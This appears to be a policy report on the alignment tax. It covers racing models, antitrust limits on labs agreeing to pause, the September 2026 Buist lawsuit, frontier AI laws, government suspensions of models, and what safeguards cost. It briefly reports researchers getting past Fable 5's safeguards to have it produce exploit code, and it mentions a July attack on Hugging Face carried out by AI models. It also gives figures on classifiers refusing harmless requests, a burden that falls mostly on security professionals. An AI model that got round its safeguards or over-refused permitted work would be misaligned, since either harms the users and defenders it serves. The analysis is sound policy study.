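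The last column applies Gan's formula for the case where each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The number of labs then has much less effect on how hard each one races. Going from three labs to four slightly lowers the required gain, because the prize becomes a smaller share of what the labs together stand to earn. The total danger still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

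It is also unclear which row describes the United States today. Someone who thinks only Anthropic and OpenAI can win would count two labs, but adding Google, Meta and SpaceXAI makes five. In Gan's main case, that is the difference between spending 11% and 95% of compute on research.

Reducing the number of labs is also a weak substitute for a common rule. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 6% with three labs under a common rule. Having fewer developers would help mainly by making it easier to agree on such a rule.

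### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition may also lead firms to deploy AI too early, because the first to market has an advantage. They compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit, as a merged company would. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, which is probably true of frontier chatbots, since companies train them by similar methods.

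A firm may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's mistakes. If several firms do this, too few enter the market. Merging the firms would remove both problems, but the merged company would still choose the deployment date that maximised its own profit. Choi and colleagues find that competition can cause harmful early deployment even when the date that maximises joint profit is also best for society.

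A merger could make products more likely to cause everyday harms. In Tsoy's model, competition led companies to invest more in safety, but a monopolist has no rival to lose customers to.

### Ways to have fewer developers

A merger is the most direct way to reduce the number of developers, but the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. High entry costs can also limit the number without anyone deciding to, and frontier training is already very expensive. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that the market for foundation models has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Felstead adds that others dispute how concentrated the industry is. Some open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so high costs may not keep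 followers far behind.

Licensing can also limit the number of developers if approval is expensive or slow. Critics object to this because it protects incumbents, but someone who wants fewer developers could see it as a benefit.

One government or a group of them could instead run the only project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Such a project could accept a large alignment tax because it would have no rivals. A national project would still have foreign rivals, and its government might create it to go faster. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

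Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest something more modest, a public project that competes with private firms but puts safety before speed. In their model, such a project can provide a safer route to AGI and make its private rivals more cautious. The University of Chicago reports that Switzerland is now pursuing a similar approach.

Having fewer developers has several drawbacks, some of which directly reduce safety. Rivals can check one another's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they ran safety tests on each other's released models. A sole developer has no rival to catch problems it misses, and its employees can't move to a competitor if they object to its practices. A dominant company can also raise prices or neglect its product without losing many customers.

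Having only one developer would also weaken the regulator. An agency that oversees five developers can compare them and learn from one what another has left out of a report. An agency that oversees one depends on that company for information and trained staff, and can hardly refuse it a licence without stopping the country's whole frontier programme. A public project would avoid a private monopoly, but it would leave one government in sole control of the most capable AI, and officials might be reluctant to publish the project's failures.

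### How antitrust law judges an agreement

Companies that remain separate need to agree with one another, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two standards.

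Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. If three bakers agreed to charge $5 for a loaf, they would break the law even if $5 was a fair price. If they instead set up a joint laboratory to test flour, a court would ask whether it led to better bread or just kept other bakers out.

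A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct that meets stated conditions. For example, a law might let developers exchange reports of security flaws if they left out prices. The table applies these ideas to three kinds of safety cooperation.

| What developers do | Likely treatment | What would add to the legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share incidents, flaws and defences | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Also sharing prices, release dates or training plans |
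| Write common safety tests | Rule of reason | Promising not to release models that fail, or designing tests that shut out rivals |
| Agree to slow down | Possibly illegal per se | A firm commitment with inspections and penalties |

The closest precedent for sharing safety findings is cybersecurity. In 2014 two antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued a statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. Felstead thinks some research on AI safety might already fit this exemption, but wants Congress to mention AI explicitly.

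Felstead (2025) reports in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information under a voluntary arrangement, though few details are public. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to released models because they feared legal scrutiny. If so, legal uncertainty has already made a safety exercise less useful, because testing before release leaves time to fix any problems found.

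The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some legal protection to companies that develop common tests. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Even so, Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns because its signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards".

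### Why an effective pause is legally risky

The cooperative research act does not protect agreements that restrict output, and a slowdown can look like one because competitors would agree to delay their products. Felstead finds that the risk depends on how the companies design the slowdown. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little to sue over. If they sign an agreement to pause, a court may find it illegal per se. In a middle version, each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This version is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop a competitor's work.

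This is a problem for the conditional commitments described earlier, which need a clear trigger, named rivals, verification and a response to cheating. Felstead points out that such features also help to prove that an agreement exists. A vague pledge is safer in court but gives rivals little reason to keep it. OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival has the same problem, because OpenAI could stop competing on its own but the rival would have to consent to the help.

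A good motive may not make a pause lawful, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it of years of litigation, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not.

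### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on Section 1 alone. The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers too, and they seek an injunction and damages of three times the loss.

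Unusually, the evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the filing cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step.

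Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

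Their account of the harm is also new. They say that subscribers pay for steady improvement, so the same price buys less if companies slow down together. They do not claim that prices rose. For example, if an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less than it would have been under competition, each subscriber would lose $12 a year. Treble damages for a year would be $36 each, or $720 million for 20 million subscribers.

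The case has clear weaknesses. Levine reports that the plaintiffs admit the alleged agreement has not yet affected any released product, though they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives. Altman accepted the plan's first step, but that step was to admit embedded evaluators and did not limit anyone's speed. Musk didn't promise anything in his remark. The reported weeks of joint work may matter more if the plaintiffs can find out what the companies discussed.

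The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer says it could "kill us all" if private companies control safety through their own agreements, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their suit therefore challenges the private agreement but leaves open a law with the same effect.

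By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. The court had not certified a class or ruled on the claims. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses on 15 October. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

### Exemption, guidance or neither

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Antitrust officials have been sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies want to keep competitors out. Bueno de Mesquita suggests more charitably that firms may support common rules because they would no longer have to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals.

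Other officials think existing law allows enough cooperation. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to bring him their concerns. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, so such work needs no exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products.

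Many antitrust experts share this view. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, still want properly structured safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

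These arguments are convincing for sharing information about flaws and writing tests. They are weaker for a slowdown, where Kanter and Khan seem to doubt that companies need to coordinate at all. Someone who accepts Gan's result that audits don't slow the race will want more than permission to cooperate on audits.

Felstead's articles discuss several kinds of legal protection, which differ mainly in whom they would bind:

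| Protection | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | Tell companies how the department views one specific plan | Does not bind private plaintiffs or states |
| New guidelines on cooperation between competitors, replacing those that the agencies withdrew in December 2024 | Explain which safety work the agencies would judge by the rule of reason | Also does not bind private plaintiffs or states |
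| Amendment to the cooperative research act | Allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review | Needs Congress |
| Exemption for sharing AI safety information, like the 2015 cybersecurity law | Protect the exchange of safety information | Needs Congress, and does not cover a slowdown |
| Legal duty to stop at set capability thresholds | Make every covered developer pause, with no agreement between them | Needs Congress, and somebody has to set the thresholds |

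Private subscribers brought the *Buist* case, so a waiver from a federal agency would probably not have prevented it, although a judge might have found the agency's reasoning persuasive. Only Congress can create a new exemption. Felstead thinks that if Congress has to act anyway, a legal duty is the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but he also thinks it is the least likely to come soon.

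## How large a cost have rules imposed, and how large could they impose?

A law that made every covered developer stop at a set capability threshold would impose a heavy cost, but no government has passed one. The frontier AI laws passed in Europe and the United States between 2023 and 2026 mostly require developers to produce documents, which costs the largest developers very little. The US government imposed the heaviest costs so far in June 2026, when it kept two companies' best models off the general market without relying on any of these laws.

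### What the laws require

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports as duties common to the California, New York and EU rules. The table sorts the duties in these laws and a newer Illinois law by type of cost.

| Type of cost | What the laws require | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | EU, California, New York, Illinois |
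| Tests | Testing for severe risks | EU, for the most capable models; California requires developers to publish their assessments but does not set the tests |
| Audits | A yearly audit by an independent firm | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Security | Protection of the model against theft | EU, for the most capable models; California requires developers to describe their security practices |
| Delay | No waiting period or prior approval | None |
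| Withheld features | No list of forbidden features, though developers may withhold some to reduce risk | None |

The laws also differ in whom they cover and how much they can fine.

| Law | Whom it covers | When it applies | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
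| California, SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

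SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

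A company that complies with one of these state laws has done most of the work needed to comply with the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country.

The required audit is the main new cost in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

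California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, places its main duty on the state, which must certify independent organisations to verify AI models by January 2028. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a second bill the same day that creates a public register of AI auditors. These laws may make outside assessment easier to buy, whereas the Illinois law requires developers to pay for it.

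California's lawmakers had considered much more expensive duties. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The draft of SB 53 described in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) still included yearly audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million, but the final law dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

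### What compliance costs

Official estimates mostly cover the cost to governments. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million on SB 53 in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, mainly for eight staff. It later asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

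The two committees' fiscal notes do not estimate what developers will spend. Supporters of SB 53 wrote that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They wanted the bill to pass, but the claim is plausible, because most large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks. A law that requires an existing practice adds little cost at first, though it makes the practice harder to abandon.

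Suppose a developer needs as many people to comply with SB 53 as the state needs to enforce it, and so spends $2 million a year. That would be 0.4% of revenue for the smallest companies subject to the law's heavier duties, which have revenue of $500 million a year. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and $2 million is about 0.003% of that.

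In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its proposed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of a typical €170,000 system. The estimate does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

Outside assessment costs more than paperwork. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in API credits (paid access to a model) to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. A hundred such investigations a year would cost $40 million, or 0.06% of $65 billion, not counting the investigators' salaries. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and METR's analysis used a model from the same family as the ones that carried out the attack. Fully independent assessors would need their own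 funds and perhaps other tools.

Anthropic's contract with Accenture, which will act as an evaluator, is a better guide to the cost of large-scale assessment. It averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of $65 billion in revenue. A company that size can easily afford it, but one with $500 million in revenue would have to spend 40% of that revenue on the same contract. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, reports that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million limit spares them compliance costs. He gives no figures, and the start-ups may mean, for example, that some duties still apply below the limit or that larger customers demand the same paperwork from them.

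### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

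Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell which of its users were American. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern.

The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

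The government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department often uses that law to tell chip makers privately that they need a licence to sell to a particular buyer. The department had never used such an order to bar all foreigners from a product, including those living in the United States. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so other developers could not learn from it how to avoid a similar one.

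Anthropic has not published what the suspension cost. Its other models stayed on sale, so it lost only the extra income the new ones would have brought. Suppose the new models would have earned a fifth of its revenue, and half of the customers who wanted them used older Claude models in the meantime. Anthropic would then have lost a tenth of its revenue for 18 days, which is 1.8 days' revenue, or 0.5% of a year's. With annual revenue of $65 billion, that is about $320 million, or 320 times California's largest fine for a single violation.

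There were other costs. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and significant compute. The partners that used Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it too, so the order temporarily weakened some of the people it was meant to protect.

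The suspension may also have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that the chance that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at will could hinder its plan to list its shares.

The order shows that a government can impose a large cost on a frontier developer within hours. But it is a poor way to sustain an alignment tax, because it bound one company while rivals kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same thing. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but through a law with a transparent and fair process. It warned that applying the order's standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A rule for all developers would need a standard that some models can pass.

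### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI more gently two weeks later. On 2 June President Trump had signed an order that asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release. OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 models, and the officials asked the company to release them first to a small group of customers.

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 government-approved companies, according to Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here*. The Next Web (2026) called it the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026), Sam Altman said the company made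 "many changes" during the talks. OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The delay probably cost OpenAI less than the suspension cost Anthropic. It lasted five fewer days, a few customers had access throughout, and nobody had to give up a product they were already using. OpenAI could also have kept using the models in its own research, so the delay reduced its sales much more than its technical lead. But the 13 days don't include any earlier delay. OpenAI had spent about a month showing officials what the models could do, and it is unclear whether it would have launched sooner without those talks.

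OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of review the normal practice because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the review as the quickest route to a wider release. A formally voluntary review can therefore restrict a release if the developer thinks refusing would bring something worse, such as the kind of suspension Anthropic had just faced.

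Nolan describes this period as one in which the government restricted and released models "with few rules or transparency". This unpredictability is itself a burden on developers. If a company knows a review will take 30 days, it can start the review 30 days earlier, but it cannot promise customers a date without knowing whether officials will approve the launch.

### What particular safeguards cost

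The cost of rules that require safer models depends on the cost of the safeguards, which developers and researchers have measured in a few cases.

| Safeguard | When the developer pays | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks, 2025 | Each time someone uses the model | 23.7% more compute, and 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Anthropic's improved classifiers, 2026 | Each time someone uses the model | About 1% more compute, and refusals of 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
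| Filtering text about biological threats out of the training data, 2025 | Once, before training | Less than 1% of the compute for training |
| Automated attacks on GPT-5.6 to find weaknesses, 2026 | Once, before release | More than 700,000 hours on A100 chips |

Anthropic's classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and block the answer. In the company's 2025 tests on 10,000 artificial attacks, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the cost of each answer. A competitor without classifiers could undercut a company with that added cost. A year later, Anthropic reported an added cost of about 1%.

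Much of the saving came from checking in two stages. A light check examines every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to a heavier check. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% to the cost of each answer and the heavy one doubles the cost of one answer in 200, together they add 1%. Gooen recommends this approach for the alignment tax as a whole, and it works here because the light check can identify which exchanges need the heavy one. OpenAI also uses two stages with GPT-5.6. If its classifiers flag a possible violation, GPT-5.6 stops writing while a larger model reviews the conversation.

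Testing GPT-5.6 also took little compute compared with training it. Training a model with 10^27 operations would take more than two billion hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as an H100, running at 40% of full speed. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5.6, but if it used about that much, the 700,000 hours of testing equalled about 0.03% of the training. At a rental price of $1.50 an hour, the testing would cost about $1 million.

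Refused requests burden users more than the compute such safeguards use. If people send a service 100 million requests a day, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 380,000 more refusals a day, most of them probably of harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that are probably safe but look somewhat like dangerous ones, and made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. Security professionals bear most of the burden, since their legitimate work looks most like an attack. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it says "carries real costs" with those customers, but it gives no figures for lost sales.

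The companies measured most of these costs themselves, on safeguards they had chosen to publish, and all of the costs come from preventing misuse by customers. None of them is the cost of making a highly capable model reliably do what its developers intend. That cost is the larger part of the alignment tax if Leike is right that today's methods will stop working on stronger models.

### What a fine of eleven days' revenue can enforce

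The EU's largest fine is 3% of yearly turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. As in the two-developer example, the deterrent is the fine multiplied by the developer's chance of having to pay it.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a day, so that its largest possible fine is about $1.1 billion. It has a new model that would raise its revenue by 20%, or $20 million a day, but the required tests would delay the launch by 30 days. It would gain $600 million by skipping the tests. The company will do them if it is sure to pay the full fine, but with a 50% chance of paying it, the expected fine is $550 million, less than it would gain by skipping them.

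The table shows how many days earlier the company would have to launch for skipping the tests to pay.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Certain to pay the fine | 50% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 days | 55 days | 22 days |
| 20% | 55 days | 27 days | 11 days |
| 50% | 22 days | 11 days | 4 days |

The fine is therefore strong enough to enforce a few weeks of testing if the regulator usually catches violations, but too weak to enforce a pause of several months before releasing an important model. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue would comply with a duty that cost up to $1.95 billion a year if a fine were certain, or up to $975 million if the chance of a fine were 50%. Complying with the laws now in force probably costs much less than that. The American state fines are far weaker. The same company takes in $1 million in about eight minutes, so it would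 need other reasons to comply, such as its reputation or fear of a lawsuit.

These calculations count all of the company's extra revenue as gain. If it kept only half of that revenue after paying for the computers that run the model, each number of days in the table would double. The calculations also assume an early launch raises sales only temporarily. If some customers stay for years with whoever reaches them first, a shorter head start would be enough to cover the fine.

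The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is a weaker penalty for a company that is growing quickly. If revenue has tripled since then, the fine equals less than four days of current revenue. It may be a stronger penalty for a large group such as Google. If the Commission counts the whole group's turnover and AI brings in a tenth of it, the fine equals 110 days of AI revenue.

The European Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with no upper limit on the cost to the developer. Suppose a quarter of a company's revenue comes from the EU and depends on the model. After 44 days, exclusion from the EU would have cost it more than the largest fine, and after three months more than twice as much. This power could enforce a much larger alignment tax than a fine could, if developers believe the Commission would use it. European companies that rely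 on the model would also lose it, and the Commission would have to weigh their complaints.

### How long a pause can last before outsiders catch up

A pause reduces the lead that participating developers have over those outside the rule. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 122 days. If developers under the rule stop completely and outsiders continue at the same speed, a 60-day pause would use up 49% of that lead and a 90-day pause would use up 74%. Two 60-day pauses would use up almost all of it.

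But outsiders may slow down once the leader stops, because they have less to copy. The table applies Gan's catch-up formula to a lead of four months.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Lead left after 60 days | Lead left after 90 days | Time to catch up if the leader never resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 months | 1.0 month | 4 months |
| 50% | 2.3 months | 1.5 months | 5.5 months |
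| 81%, the share in Gan's main example | 2.4 months | 1.8 months | 8.2 months |

Copying has little effect on how much of the lead a short pause removes, because the follower still has plenty to learn from the leader for the first few weeks, but it matters more in a long pause. It also helps the leader rebuild its lead afterwards, since a follower that is close behind has less to copy and so moves more slowly than the leader. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, a lead that a 90-day pause has cut to 1.5 months grows back to about 2.8 months after six months of racing. Without copying, the same pause leaves a lead of one month, which does not grow back, and a second 90-day pause would put the follower ahead.

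The four-month figure measures general capability and may be wrong for the rivals that matter most. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and a pause of 60 to 90 days would use only 25 to 37% of an eight-month lead. But a foreign developer may keep its best models private, which would make its lag look longer than it is. These calculations also hold only if all the leading developers pause together, outsiders don't gain compute faster during the pause, and nobody steals the leader's unreleased model, since a theft would close the whole gap at once.

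Amodei's proposed waiting period would shorten a lead by less than these sums suggest, because research would continue with the previous model. If the new model would make researchers 1.5 times as fast, 90 days of work with the previous model would equal 60 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back 30 days, or a quarter of a four-month lead. If it would make them three times as fast, the wait would set them back 60 days, or half of the lead.
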